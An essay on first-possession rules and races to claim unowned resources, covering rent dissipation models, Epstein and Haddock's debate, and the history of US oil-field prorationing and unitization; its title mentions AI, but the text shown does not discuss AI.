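# First-possession rules and races to claim resources: the evidence from oil, land and fisheries, and what it implies for AI

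## What first possession is and why it causes races

First possession is the rule that an unowned thing belongs to whoever takes control of it first. A shell on a public beach belongs to the person who picks it up, even if someone else wanted it more. Bouckaert (1999), in *Original Assignment of Private Property*, traces the rule back to Roman law, which gave wild animals and abandoned goods to the first taker, and finds that people still use it for parking spaces and restaurant seats. Lawyers need the rule because every chain of ownership has to begin somewhere. Most people get a thing from an earlier owner, but the first owner, as Oliar and Stern explain in *Right on Time* (2019), got it by doing whatever the law counted as taking possession.

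Economists are more critical of the rule. When a resource goes to whoever claims it first, people will spend money and effort to be first, and this can use up much, and sometimes all, of what the resource is worth.

What counts as possession varies. In *Pierson v. Post* (1805), a New York court awarded a fox to the man who killed it rather than the man who had been chasing it, though one judge dissented in favor of the pursuer. *First Possession and Intellectual Property* (2026), a teaching supplement from Patently-O, compares this to patents, where filing the application takes the place of the kill. According to Lueck and Miceli's *Property Rights and Property Law* (2004), nineteenth-century Atlantic whalers usually had to have a harpoon fixed in a whale to own it, but with the aggressive sperm whale, the first crew to harpoon one kept its claim as long as it stayed in fresh pursuit.

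Oliar and Stern point out that an early award of ownership may go to someone who never manages to capture or use the resource. A late award keeps several parties spending for longer, or deters them from trying because a rival might take the result of their work.

The rule of capture is first possession applied to a resource that moves, such as underground oil, which belongs to nobody until a landowner pumps it up. Such a resource is a common pool, meaning that several parties draw on it and each one's take leaves less for the rest. Economists define rent as the value of a resource above the cost of using it in the best way, so a field that grows 100 worth of grain for 70 worth of seed and labour has a rent of 30. Rent dissipation is the loss of that surplus through the effort, haste or damage of competing for it. If two farmers each spend 15 on guards and fences to get the field before the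 other, their combined spending uses up the whole rent of 30, even though the field still produces the same grain.

### Claiming the stock and capturing the flow

Much of the later analysis rests on a distinction Dean Lueck drew in *The Rule of First Possession and the Design of the Law* (1995). A rule of first possession can award the whole resource, which economists call the stock, or only what somebody takes out of it, the flow. With bison, for example, a rule could give the living herd to the first person to claim it, or one dead bison to the person who shot it. The second rule prevailed on the American plains because, as Lueck and Miceli explain, nobody could afford to enforce a claim to a live herd.

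When first possession gives the claimant the stock, would-be owners race to claim it and waste value by committing money and labour too early, but the resource is not damaged. When it gives the claimant only the flow, nobody can stop others from taking, so everybody takes too much and may damage the source.

Bouckaert illustrates overuse with a river in drying country, where each user pays 10 to draw water. With 50 users, each gets water worth 60, and their combined net gain is 2,500, the highest total possible. But a newcomer considers only his own gain. When ten more people arrive, each user's water is worth only 50, so each newcomer still gains 40 while the total falls to 2,400. People keep coming until there are 90 users, each getting back just the 10 he paid.

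Lueck and Miceli give the general condition. With n identical users, effort settles where

(n − 1)/n × average return + 1/n × marginal return = cost of a unit of effort.

The marginal return is what one more unit of effort adds to the total take. A single owner (n = 1) adds effort until the marginal return equals the cost of that unit, which is the efficient point. As n grows, each user's decision depends more on the average return, because he counts water taken from his neighbours as a gain. With very many users, the average return equals the cost per unit of effort, and no rent remains.

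Lueck's 1995 paper was partly an attempt to explain existing law. Lueck argued that when a race is likely, the law tends to assign possession at the moment when claimants differ most from one another. When capture could lead to overuse, the law tends to limit who may take the resource and to restrict the sale of that right. A numerical example of a race shows why differences between claimants matter so much.

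### Claiming too early

The model comes from Yoram Barzel's *Optimal timing of innovations* (1968), which dealt with inventions. Lueck later applied it to land and other assets. The formulas below come from Lueck and Miceli, and the numbers are only an illustration.

Take a plot of land that costs 100 to develop, and suppose that developing it is what counts as claiming it. It would yield a rent of 2 a year today, and that figure grows by 3 percent a year as the population does. Money earns 5 percent elsewhere. Someone who claims the plot in year T gets a net value, in today's money, of

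100e^(−0.02T) − 100e^(−0.05T).

The first term is today's value of all the rents from year T onward. It starts at 2/(0.05 − 0.03) = 100 and falls by about 2 percent for each year of delay. The second term is today's value of the development cost, which falls by about 5 percent for each year of delay, so waiting increases the net value up to a point. The 100 needed for development could earn 5 a year elsewhere, so the best time to develop the land is when the rent reaches 5, which takes ln(2.5)/0.03, or 30.5 years. A person with no rivals would wait until then, and the right to do so is worth 32.6 today.

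A rival with exactly the same costs pushes the claim earlier. If one of the two plans to claim in year 30.5, the other can claim in year 30 and take everything. The first then has a reason to claim in year 29, and the other in year 28. This continues until a claim is worth nothing, which in this example happens at year 0. Whoever claims then ties up money that would have earned 5 a year in return for a rent that starts at 2. The claimant loses money for three decades, though a little less each year, and earns a surplus afterwards. In present value, the early losses and the later surplus are both 32.6, so they cancel out.

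This kind of waste is easy to miss, partly because the land is undamaged. An observer in year 10 would see a working farm with an owner and might well call the rule a success.

The formulas also show that a race brings the claim forward by ln(r/(r − g))/g years, where r is the interest rate and g the growth rate, regardless of the cost of the claim or the size of the first rent. Faster growth makes the claim more premature. With growth at 1 percent instead of 3, identical rivals would claim about 22 years too soon, and at 4 percent about 40 years too soon.

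### When the claimants differ

The example so far assumes identical claimants. Suppose instead that one claimant can develop the plot for 80, while the next-best would have to spend 100. Without a rival, she would wait until the rent reached 4, in year 23, and the plot would be worth 37.8 to her. But her rival would break even by developing it at year 0, so she has to move just before then. She spends 80 to get rents worth 100, so she gains 20 instead of 37.8.

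If her rival's cost were 120, he would not break even until year 6, so she could wait nearly that long and keep 29.5. If it were 150, she could wait 13 years and keep 35.6. If the next-best claimant's cost were 200 or more, he could not break even before the date she would have chosen without a rival, so there would be no race, even under the same rule.

So the waste depends on how similar the two claimants with the lowest costs are. Bouckaert stresses that if their costs are nearly equal, a wide spread of costs among claimants as a whole does nothing to slow the race. He adds that the law can sometimes create a difference between claimants. For example, a finders-keepers rule gives a thing to whoever happens to find it, and it is hard for people to race when chance decides who wins.

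The race described above assumes that neither claimant knows the other's costs. Lueck and Miceli cite game-theory work from the 1980s in which all the claimants know each other's costs. In that case, only the claimant with the lowest costs enters, because nobody else expects to gain, and she can take her time. Real rivals are unlikely to know this much about each other, since they usually have reasons to hide their costs, but the result does suggest that secrecy encourages races.

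A rival can also spend money to match a cost advantage. If he brings his cost down from 100 to 80, the two have equal costs again and the waste returns, part of it now being what he spent to catch up. Lueck and Miceli doubt that rivals usually close the whole gap. Talent and luck are hard to buy, so some of the gap tends to survive, and with it some of the rent.

In *Right on Time: Not Quite Right on Economics* (2020), Douglas Allen argues that allocation by first possession always destroys the whole gain at the margin, whether it takes six minutes or ten years, but that the total loss depends on how people differ in what they give up to race. One of his examples is queuing for underpriced concert tickets. The last person to get a ticket gives up waiting time worth as much to them as the discount, while someone who values their time less keeps part of the gain.

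*The Economics of First Possession Rights to a Heterogeneous Resource* examines claims to stream water in the American West. It finds no basis for dissipation there, even in a rush, so long as searching revealed what a site was like and people respected one another's claims. This fits uneasily with the argument that evenly matched rivals dissipate a resource's value, because the claimants were alike in one important respect: none of them knew where the best diversion sites were. But the sites differed, later arrivals learned from each claim, and people ended up with rights of different value. Perhaps a rush need not become a wasteful race when there are many different things to claim.

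Differences between claimants also make it harder to end open access later. *Endogenous First-Possession Property Rights in Open-Access Resources* argues that low-cost users of oil and fish develop skills, equipment and private knowledge that protect their earnings, and that they then resist reforms that would raise total earnings across all users. The high-cost users could in principle pay them to agree, but this seems not to happen because they would offer less than the low-cost users would accept.

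### Spending to win

In some struggles over unowned things, rivals spend money or effort to improve their odds of winning rather than to get there first. Economists model these separately, as contests. Corchón's survey, *The theory of contests*, covers lawsuits, lobbying, wars and patents. In the simplest version, each party's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. If two equal rivals compete for a prize of 100, each does best to spend 25 when the other spends 25, so together they spend half the value of the prize. With n equal rivals, total spending is (n − 1)/n of the prize.

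In a contest, every entrant, including the losers, spends resources, and the prize's value does not depend on when it is claimed. In Barzel's race for the plot, by contrast, only the winner develops the land, and the entire loss comes from developing it too early. Two identical rivals are enough to eliminate the entire gain in Barzel's race, while a contest comes close to that only with many entrants.

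The table compares the two with the capture of a flow. Its last column follows from Lueck and Miceli's condition, assuming that average returns fall linearly as use grows.

| Identical rivals | Rent lost in a race to claim a stock | Rent lost in a simple contest | Rent lost under capture of a flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 50% | 11% |
| 4 | 100% | 75% | 36% |
| 10 | 100% | 90% | 67% |

These results describe idealised, identical rivals and are not forecasts. Differences between rivals reduce the waste in contests too. By Corchón's formulas, if effort costs one of two rivals three times what it costs the other, together they spend three-eighths of the prize instead of half. A third party facing two evenly matched rivals stays out if effort costs it at least twice what it costs each of them.

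The order of moves also affects how much is spent. *Optimal Sequential Contests* (2018) shows that three players who move in turn, each seeing what the earlier ones spent, use up about 79 percent of the prize, more than four players who move all at once. Letting rivals watch each other therefore makes this kind of contest more wasteful, whereas full information reduces waste in the timing model. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (2026) proves that when a prize depends on a series of rounds, expected spending is always less than the prize's value, though the upper limit approaches that value as the minimum number of rounds needed to win increases. Real people may waste more than the theory predicts, since players in the laboratory studies reviewed in *Evolutionary Equilibrium in Contests* often spend more than these formulas predict, and in some studies the group spends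 more than the prize is worth.

### Epstein's defence and Haddock's reply

The best-known defence of first possession is Richard Epstein's, in *Past and Future*, a 1986 article on time in property law. Epstein, a law professor at the University of Chicago, thought that the rule's great merit was how little it requires of anyone. Because time has only one dimension, a single fact, who got there first, can settle any number of competing claims. Everything ends up with exactly one owner, who can then sell it or improve it. The state need only protect what people have acquired, and nobody's property depends on the favour of a king or a legislature.

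Epstein compared first possession with rules that weigh several factors, such as giving land to the first person to make substantial use of it. Such rules lead to lawsuits over how substantial the use must be and how much of a head start should outweigh it, and ownership remains uncertain until a court decides. Epstein admitted that first possession encourages people to claim too early, but held that "that cost is tolerable in light of the alternatives." If the state grants land instead, he argued, people shift their spending from claiming land to influencing the legislature.

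David Haddock's *First Possession Versus Optimal Timing* replied in the same journal issue and objected to the word "tolerable". In his example, Eastern farmers are considering a plot in the West. The resources needed for a farm earn 200 a year in the East. In the West, their earnings would rise by 10 a year and reach 200 in some future year. At a discount rate of 10 percent, the farmers occupy the plot exactly ten years before that date, and their losses up to then cancel the entire later gain. Haddock wrote that calling this outcome tolerable means accepting the loss of the whole benefit of bringing new land into use.

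Haddock also argued that having a single dimension is no special virtue, because "mightiest possession" has one too and explains more of history. The Normans, for example, took England from the Saxons even though the Saxons were known to have arrived earlier. First possession itself depends on force, he argued, since someone has to stop the second comer. He also rejected Epstein's treatment of oil, gas and fish as awkward exceptions. In his view, any asset that is valuable, unclaimed and open to the first taker is a common pool, and even where the total take is fixed, people will devote a lot of resources to getting their units before someone else does.

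Haddock conceded that an existing property title deserves respect even if its owner got it wastefully, because the waste is in the past and upsetting the title would only discourage investment. He also conceded that some form of first possession may be the only workable incentive to look for undiscovered things, since nobody can auction or tax something that hasn't been imagined yet. But he wanted a time limit on the reward, which would make the prize smaller and give people less reason to hurry.

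Neither Haddock's argument nor Epstein's seems fully convincing. Haddock's result that the race destroys all the value depends on the farmers being identical. In the example with costs of 80 and 100, the rule destroys a little under half the value, and with a big enough gap between the farmers' costs it destroys nothing. Epstein's case depends on what the alternatives cost, but he offered no measure of that. Lueck and Miceli note that scholars have reached opposite conclusions about the same history, such as the settlement of the American frontier.

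### Other ways to hand out unowned things

In an auction, the state takes title and sells to the highest bidder, who can then wait for the best time to use the resource because nobody else can claim it first. A lottery draws names, so being fast gives no advantage. A quota caps the total take and divides it among the users. In oil fields this is called prorationing, and in fisheries the equivalent is the catch share, a secure right to a fixed part of the total allowed catch. Unitization puts a whole oil field under one operator and splits the costs and revenue by formula.

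None of these is free. Before an auction, the state has to survey the resource and decide how to divide it. Afterwards it has to keep trespassers off, and if bidders doubt that it can, they will bid low. Interest groups will also lobby over the auction's design. All this takes time, and Lueck and Miceli cite an estimate that such delay cost around $9 billion in Britain's auctions of radio spectrum. Haddock himself noted that if governments can get rich by seizing title to unowned things, they will race each other to do it.

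Regulators also commonly rely on first possession when they create fishing quotas or pollution permits, allocating the first ones according to past catch or past emissions. *Regulation and Deregulation*, which compares the first allocation of oil and gas unit shares, emission permits and fishing quotas, finds that first possession dominates wherever there are existing users, and that governments rarely use lotteries or auctions.

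## Oil under the rule of capture

Oil sits in the pores of underground rock, usually with natural gas above it and water below. A well lowers the pressure around it, so the gas and water push oil toward the well from every side, including from under the neighbours' land. How far the oil travels depends on the pressure, the thickness of the oil and the porosity of the rock. A firm that drills more wells draws oil in faster and gets a larger share of the field.

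That pressure has to last for the whole life of the field, and fast production uses it up. Libecap and Wiggins (1984) explain in *Contractual Responses to the Common Pool* that rapid withdrawal brings up more gas and water with each barrel. The pressure falls, leaving pockets of oil that only expensive methods can reach.

American judges decided who owned this oil before anyone knew much about how it moved. Kramer, in *Unitization* (2015), attributes the rule of capture partly to that ignorance and partly to the need for a predictable rule. In *Westmoreland & Cambria Natural Gas Co. v. De Witt* (1889), the Pennsylvania Supreme Court, among the first to adopt the rule, compared oil and gas to wild animals, which a landowner loses once they wander onto someone else's land. The U.S. Supreme Court endorsed this reasoning in *Brown v. Spilman* (1895), citing a Pennsylvania case from 1875.

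The Pennsylvania court applied the rule broadly. In *Hague v. Wheeler* (1893), three owners had drilled into one gas deposit, and the one who had no buyer let his gas escape into the air. The court held that he could do as he liked with it. In *Barnard v. Monongahela Natural Gas Co.* (1907), the court considered what a landowner could do about a neighbour's well close to the boundary and answered, "Nothing; only go and do likewise."

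States could set limits. In *Ohio Oil Co. v. Indiana* (1900), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld an Indiana law against letting gas escape for more than two days. But few courts changed the rule themselves, and it is still in force. According to a law journal at Duquesne University School of Law, Pennsylvania's highest court has held that fracking companies may drain a neighbour's gas through pressure differences, as long as they do not physically invade the neighbour's land.

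Leasing practices also brought more firms onto each oil field and pushed them to start producing sooner. A landowner usually leased the drilling rights to a firm, and one field could lie under more than a hundred separately owned plots. Libecap and Wiggins describe how landowners avoided firms that were already drilling on neighboring plots, since those firms could drain their oil from there. Landowners also wrote short leases that expired unless production began quickly.

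### What the race cost

Drillers found the Hendrick field in West Texas in the late 1920s and worked it almost without restriction until May 1928. They drilled one well for every 10 acres, at $57,000 each, although the rock was so porous that one well per 80 acres would have drained the field rapidly. So for every 80 acres they spent $456,000 on wells when $57,000 would have been enough. The drilling also used up the reservoir's pressure, so firms soon had to pump oil that would otherwise have flowed by itself until late in the field's life.

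The firms at Hendrick then had to store the oil, and they spent $3.84 million on new tanks in the first five months of 1928. On the neighbouring Yates field, where firms had agreed to limit output, storage had cost a total of $274,000, even though the field was larger. A well at Yates also cost only $15,000, which should have made a drilling race there more tempting.

Other estimates from the period suggest that Hendrick was not unusual. Libecap (2018), in *Douglass C. North*, reports that fires in surface storage destroyed a tenth of California's output in 1910. In 1914 the director of the U.S. Bureau of Mines estimated that unnecessary wells cost a little over $50 million that year, a quarter of the value of all American oil production.

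The most dramatic figures concern oil left in the ground. In the 1920s the Federal Oil Conservation Board, set up by President Coolidge, estimated that competitive extraction recovered 20 to 25 percent of the oil in a field, and that controlled extraction could recover 85 to 90 percent. The estimate for controlled extraction looks far too high. In *Geological Characterization of Texas Oil Reservoirs*, Galloway, Garrett and colleagues (1982) expected conventional methods to recover about 33 percent of the oil discovered in Texas, even after half a century of output controls. They also found that the parts of a reservoir that wells have already drained commonly keep a residue of 15 to 35 percent, which ordinary production cannot move.

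Competition is also only one influence on how much of a field's oil is recovered. Fisher and Galloway (1983), in *Potential for Additional Oil Recovery in Texas*, attribute recovery mainly to the source of the pressure, the type of rock and the properties of the oil. The East Texas field had the most intense race, yet its recovery rate was high. Racing surely left some oil in the ground, but the unnecessary wells and tanks are much better documented.

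### Which fields reached agreement

Every firm on a field stood to gain if they all extracted oil more slowly. Libecap and Wiggins studied five large fields in Texas and Oklahoma, found between 1926 and 1930, to see why some groups of firms managed to slow down and others did not.

Their explanation starts from each firm's share of the field. An extra barrel lowers the pressure and so makes the remaining oil more expensive for everyone to produce. A firm with share s of the output goes on producing until

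price = direct cost of one more barrel + s × cost which that barrel adds across the whole field.

Suppose an extra barrel costs the whole field 50 cents in lost pressure. A firm with 70 percent of the output bears 35 cents of that and has a good reason to hold back, while a firm with 1 percent bears only half a cent. Small firms also depended more on oil that flowed in from neighboring land, and the faster they pumped, the more flowed in. In East Texas, seven firms with a combined 94 acres produced 50,000 barrels a day, roughly 500 per acre, when the field averaged 10 per acre.

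A plain count of firms doesn't reflect these differences in size, so Libecap and Wiggins also calculated how many equal-sized firms would give the same degree of concentration. This number is 1 divided by the sum of the squares of each firm's share of the wells. At Yates, one firm had 12 of the first 17 wells and five others had one each, so the number was 1.9.

| Field | Firms with wells | Equal-sized equivalent | Private agreement | What limited output |
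|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yates | 6 | 1.9 | Within 2 months | The private agreement |
| Oklahoma City | 10 or 18 (both figures appear) | 5.0 | Within 1 month | Private agreement, then state quotas |
| Hendrick | 18 | 10.0 | None | State quotas |
| Seminole | 27 | 14.0 | None | State quotas |
| East Texas | 147 | 64.6 | None | Troops in 1931, federal controls in 1933 |

The order is striking, but five fields are a small sample, and they differed in other ways too. Libecap and Wiggins found no pattern between drilling costs and outcomes. Yates and East Texas had the cheapest wells but opposite results. Field size didn't explain the outcomes either.

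Oklahoma City provides better evidence, because the concentration of ownership changed within a single field. One company held 67 percent of the acreage at the start, and the firms quickly agreed to limit drilling. Then the field turned out to extend under the city, where the plots were tiny. By February 1932 the field had 57 more firms than in December 1929, and 45 of the newcomers owned fewer than five wells. The private limits broke down, and the large firms asked the state to intervene. Over the next two years, trade journals listed 16 firms as breaking or challenging the state's quotas, and none of them was large.

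This fits awkwardly with *Endogenous First-Possession Property Rights in Open-Access Resources*, in which low-cost users resist reform. The small oil firms generally had higher costs than the large ones. But a well-placed plot let its owner draw oil from under neighboring land, which gave the owner a reason to resist reform.

Yates may also have been less orderly than the table suggests. Libecap and Wiggins report full compliance, but *The Oil Wars*, by the Texas State Library and Archives Commission, reports that two large companies, Gulf and Pure, stayed out of the agreement and that overproduction continued. Yates also had no pipeline, and Humble Oil, a forerunner of Exxon, offered to build one if the operators accepted limits. Perhaps the pipeline mattered as much as the small number of firms. However, operators in East Texas rejected a similar offer from Humble that required them to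 operate in 20-acre units, according to the Commission.

East Texas, discovered in October 1930, was the largest oil field found so far. It was shallow and cheap to drill, and by early 1933 it had more than 1,000 firms and 10,000 wells. The price of oil fell to a few cents a barrel, well below the average cost of production. But new wells flowed without pumping, so once a firm had paid for the drilling, selling at that price seemed better than not selling.

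In April 1931, the Texas Railroad Commission, a state agency that regulated oil as well as railways, ordered cuts in oil production. Producers ignored the order or got court injunctions against it. According to the Texas State Library and Archives Commission, 1,200 producers met in August and voted unanimously to ask the governor for martial law. He sent 1,100 soldiers and shut the field down. The courts later ruled the martial law order invalid. Large amounts of "hot oil", produced above quota, continued to leave the field until the federal government banned its shipment between states in 1933.

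### Quotas that rewarded drilling

The usual remedy was prorationing, in which a state agency or a committee of firms set production quotas. Libecap and Wiggins think this was easier to agree on than handing the whole field to one operator, because nobody had to work out in advance what each plot was worth. The firms still had to choose a formula for the quotas. A quota based on acreage stopped small firms from draining their neighbours. A quota per well let small firms increase their share by drilling, so large firms and regulators offered it to win the small firms' support.

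Under this formula, a new well only moves part of the quota from other firms to its owner, without raising the field's permitted output. This is almost exactly the simple contest described earlier, in which each party's share of the prize equals its share of the spending. With many firms, total spending in such a contest can nearly equal the value of the prize.

Firms in the Yates field responded quickly to changes in how quotas were set. The first private quotas were per well and soon led to overdrilling, so the operators switched to quotas based on acreage, and the extra drilling stopped. When the state took over enforcement, it based half of each quota on the number of wells, and firms immediately drilled 51 new ones at a cost of $750,000.

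The commission first set quotas in East Texas by acreage, giving each unit of 20 or 40 acres the same allowance whether it had one well or ten. A lawyer on the commission's side said this treated the owner "as if he were a fool for having drilled four wells". A federal court struck down those quotas in July 1931, and in September the commission allowed every well 225 barrels a day instead. Over the next year and a half, firms drilled an average of 110 wells a week. To keep total output near its target, the commission had to keep cutting the allowance per well, which fell to 37 barrels a day by December 1932.

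At that point, firms in East Texas began to take advantage of a Texas law that guaranteed 40 barrels a day to wells that needed a pump. The law was meant to protect high-cost producers, but the firms spent $3,500 a well to put pumps on wells that flowed without them.

A congressional committee later reported that the quota rules had helped bring about 23,000 unnecessary wells in East Texas. At $26,000 each, they cost about $600 million. Engineers told the committee that 3,000 wells could have drained the field.

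Libecap and Wiggins nevertheless call prorationing an effective partial solution. They cite a comparison of 20 fields, ten discovered before regulation and ten after. After fifteen years, the older fields were producing 8.6 percent of their peak output and the newer ones 73.9 percent. This comparison overstates the benefit, because a cap on output lowers the peak, so a regulated field would show a gentler decline even if it never yielded an extra barrel. Still, Libecap and Wiggins have other evidence that slower withdrawal preserved pressure, and they argue that small firms would not have accepted a stricter scheme. Getting those firms' consent was expensive. Libecap and Wiggins quote an estimate by the economist Morris Adelman that prorationing added $4 billion a year to American production costs, though Libecap later gives Adelman's figure as $2 billion.

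### Conservation or price-fixing?

Limiting output preserves a field's pressure, but it also raises the price of oil, and many people suspected that this was the real purpose. The judges who struck down the first East Texas quotas agreed. The Railroad Commission had ordered Alfred MacMillan, a producer whose wells could yield 50,000 barrels a day, to cut back to 1,455. In *MacMillan v. Railroad Commission of Texas* (1931), the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas found that the commission had set the limit without testing how much oil the field could safely produce. The commission had also written to oil buyers, urging them to pay close to the posted price and to refuse oil from anyone who ignored the quotas. Texas law at the time expressly excluded "economic waste" from the waste the commission could prevent. The court concluded that the commission was managing prices under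 a "thinly veiled pretense" of conservation.

The judges based their decision on what the legislature had authorized and did not settle whether prorationing conserves oil. They accepted that there was some evidence it could prolong the life of a field, but considered this largely theory. The following year, in a case from Oklahoma, the U.S. Supreme Court upheld quotas as a way to prevent waste and left open whether the state could also regulate prices. Texas producers changed their minds as prices kept falling. In late 1932, after the Railroad Commission lost in court again, 1,500 oilmen met to protest and ask for a stronger law, which the Texas State Library and Archives Commission calls a complete turnaround from the year before. The legislature then allowed the Railroad Commission to take market demand into account.

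It is hard to deny that prorationing supported prices from then on. *The Political Economy of Crude Oil Cartelization in the United States, 1933–1972* (1989) describes the system as a government-sponsored cartel. Each month the federal Bureau of Mines forecast the demand for oil and divided it among the producing states, whose agencies used the figures to set production limits. The states declared in their agreement that its purpose was not to fix prices, but prices held steady even when new discoveries raised the country's known reserves by more than a third in a single year. A 1949 Senate committee study, quoted by The Texas Observer (2008), described "a perfect pattern of monopolistic control over oil production". The Texas State Library and Archives Commission accepts in *The Power Years* that prices were considerably higher than they would have been in a free market.

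*Political Constraints on Government Cartelization* (Smith and Libecap, 2001) finds that Texas's quotas favoured high-cost producers and so reduced the cartel's total profit. A cartel that wanted the most profit would have closed its expensive wells and produced from the cheap ones. Small local firms were numerous and had political influence, and the commissioners were elected.

The conservation argument and the cartel objection both seem right, since the same limit on output conserved oil and raised its price. The higher price was mostly a transfer from buyers to producers, which economists do not count as waste. But where regulators set quotas per well, the higher price also made drilling another well more profitable, and some of the extra money buyers paid was spent on wells that the field did not need.

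## Pooling oil fields by unitization

Unitization goes further than prorationing because one firm, the unit operator, runs the whole field on behalf of the others. The operator is usually the firm with the largest holding. It has no reason to drain its neighbours' land, because its share of the revenue is the same wherever the oil comes up.

### How a unit works

The Bureau of Land Management (2011), which oversees oil leases on federal land, publishes a model agreement for areas where nobody has proved that there is oil. Whoever proposes the unit must invite everyone with rights to the oil. Some may refuse, but those who sign must hold enough of the area to have "reasonably effective control" of operations. The signers keep their leases and give the operator the exclusive right to drill and produce on them. The operator has six months to start a test well, and must then keep drilling, one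 well at a time, until a well is profitable or the area proves barren.

Once a well is profitable, the operator maps the land that the well has shown to be productive, known as the participating area. The owners of that land share the output by acreage, so a firm with 100 acres of a 1,000-acre area gets 10 percent, even if all the wells are on other firms' leases. When later wells show that more land is productive, its owners join and the operator recalculates the percentages, but nobody has to pay back earlier income. Drilling anywhere in the unit also counts as drilling on every lease in it, which removes the pressure that short leases created to drill at once.

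A unit is harder to set up on a field that firms have already drilled, because they know by then that some leases are richer than others and need a formula that reflects what each lease would contribute. Under the model law of the Interstate Oil and Gas Compact Commission (IOGCC), an association of oil-producing states, firms get credit for the wells, tanks and pumps they bring, and they vote on operations in proportion to their share of the costs. Once the unit is set up, the operator plugs many of the existing wells and turns others into injection wells, which force water or gas into the rock to drive oil toward the wells that still produce.

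Firms normally settle the formula permanently. Libecap and Wiggins (1985), in *The Influence of Private Contractual Failure on Regulation*, studied units in Oklahoma, Texas and Wyoming from 1948 to 1975 and found that firms did not revise their shares to reflect later production. Once the operator has closed wells and changed the flow of oil underground, nobody can tell which lease a barrel came from, or which lease would have produced it without the unit. A firm that accepts too low a share is therefore unlikely to be able to prove it later.

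Some agreements let firms reopen the shares. According to GEO ExPro's *Who Owns the Oil*, preparing a case for the expert who decides can take a team months or even years, and in a large field a shift of 1 percent may be worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Weaver and Asmus, in *Unitizing Oil and Gas Fields Around the World*, note a trend toward agreements that rule out reopening the shares.

### Large gains, few units

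By 1947, firms had fully unitized only 12 of some 3,000 American oil fields, according to figures cited by Libecap and Wiggins. They seem to have missed large gains. In 1957 the *Oil and Gas Journal*, a trade paper, estimated that fully unitized fields yielded 44 percent of their oil and partly unitized ones 39 percent. On a field with 100 million barrels, the difference was worth more than $15 million. At the West Cement Medrano field in Oklahoma, the operator closed the wells that released the most gas and pumped the gas back underground. Libecap and Wiggins report that by 1951 the field was producing 70,000 barrels a day more than it would have without unitization.

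They also point out that in 1980 the United States had 88 percent of the world's active oil wells but produced only 14 percent of its oil. This is weaker evidence, since an old oil industry would have many low-output wells anyway. But there were good reasons for the problem to be worse in America. In most other countries the government owns the oil, and Weaver and Asmus explain that a single licence often covers many thousands of acres, sometimes a whole geological structure. One firm may then control the whole field from the start.

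The law explains part of the puzzle. Texas antitrust rules effectively made unitization illegal until 1949. State agencies also held back the output of new units, because under a fixed state quota any increase for one field meant a cut for another. But removing the legal barrier in Texas made little difference at first. In 1957, field-wide units still produced only 5 percent of the state's oil.

### Why firms could not agree on shares

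Libecap and Wiggins trace the failures mainly to what firms learned by drilling. Before anyone drills, the leases on a promising structure look much alike. No firm knows whether a simple formula such as acreage will favour it, so the firms can concentrate on the total gain. Once a firm drills a well, it learns about the rock and oil nearby but little about the rest of the field, so it knows its own lease better than anyone else does.

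Some facts that determine a lease's value, such as the number of wells and their past output, are easy to check, but many are not. Engineers have to estimate the thickness and porosity of the rock between wells from a few measurements, and their methods differ. How a firm has managed its wells also affects their output, but the details are in its own records, which rivals may not trust. On the Prentice field in West Texas, the firms' estimates of porosity differed by 60 to 100 percent, which helped delay agreement for nine years.

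A firm that thinks its lease is undervalued must weigh a larger share against the value the field loses through delay. Suppose the field is worth 1,000 if the firms unitize now and 900 if they wait two years, leaving aside what they earn in the meantime. A small firm would get a 5 percent share based on the public data, but it thinks its own records justify 6 percent and expects two more years of production to prove this. It would get 50 by signing now and 54 by waiting, so it waits. A large firm that is offered 50 percent now and expects 51 percent after two years would get 500 by signing and 459 by waiting, so it signs.

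Small firms with very productive leases were the most likely to hold out, because their leases were the hardest to value and they had no other land on the field that would suffer from the delay. Buying out the holdouts didn't solve the problem, because any firm could claim to have favourable private information to get a payment. Estimates of the leases' value converged as the oil ran down, so firms typically agreed late in a field's life, when there was less left to save.

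Where talks on unitizing a whole field failed, some firms formed smaller units on parts of it. The 71,000-acre Slaughter field in West Texas ended up with 28 units, ranging from 80 to 4,380 acres. The operators drilled 427 water injection wells along the unit boundaries to stop oil from crossing them. These wells cost about $156 million in total, and a single unit would not have needed them.

A firm that says its lease is worth more may believe it or may be holding out for a better deal, and it is hard to tell which. But *Imperfect Information, Multilateral Bargaining, and Unitization* reports a laboratory experiment, modelled on these negotiations, that supports the view that imperfect information undermines agreement. Small firms also had an advantage to protect under the per-well quotas. Pride may also play a part. MacDonald, in *Land Tenure Patterns and Unitization Legislation*, observes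 that an oil company has to operate some wells to be taken seriously, which makes it reluctant to hand over control.

### Three sets of rules

If drilling creates the disagreement, firms should find it much easier to unitize before they drill. Federal policy encouraged them to do so. A company could lease at most 246,080 acres of federal land in any one state, but land in a unit did not count toward the limit. Leases in a unit also lasted as long as the unit did. Oklahoma and Texas allowed units only on developed land. Oklahoma could force the remaining firms to join once those with 63 percent of the acreage agreed, whereas Texas required everyone's consent.

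Libecap and Wiggins compared how much oil came from field-wide units under each set of rules. They used Wyoming to represent federal policy because most of the state's oil land was federal.

| | Wyoming (mostly federal land) | Oklahoma | Texas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual time of agreement | Before discovery | After development | Late in the field's life |
| Consent needed | Enough owners for effective control | 63% by acreage (85% before 1951) | Unanimous |
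| Output from field-wide units, 1948 | 58% | 9% | 0% |
| 1960 | 64% | 24% | 7% |
| 1975 | 82% | 38% | 20% |

Oklahoma used its power to compel unitization. In a random sample of 261 fields, 134 of the units went ahead without unanimous approval, with support as low as 67 percent. Compulsion also seems to have prevented fields from being split into several units, as Slaughter was. The *Oil and Gas Journal* ran articles on 21 Texas fields between 1950 and 1970, and at least 16 of them had several units. There were no such cases in its articles on six Oklahoma fields.

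Libecap and Wiggins tried to allow for two other differences between the states, field size and depletion. Small fields should be easier to unitize because they have fewer firms, and so should nearly exhausted ones, because the estimates have converged. They regressed the unitized share on average output per field and the proportion of known oil already extracted, using 84 observations, one per state per year. They let the baseline and both effects vary by state. At the average values for the period, they estimated that federal rules raised the unitized share by 58 percentage points compared with Texas, and Oklahoma's rules by 37. For 1975 alone, the figures were 59 and 14.

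The 37-point estimate is difficult to accept because Oklahoma's actual share was never more than 24 points above that of Texas in any single year. Matching units to fields was difficult, and Libecap and Wiggins warn that they may have understated Oklahoma's share in some years, though probably not by enough to explain the difference between 24 and 37 points.

A more basic problem is that each set of rules applied in only one of the three states, so the regression can't separate the effect of the rules from the effect of other differences between the states. Federal leases were large, for example, so fewer firms had to agree. Having fewer firms had already made agreement easier at Yates, without any help from federal rules.

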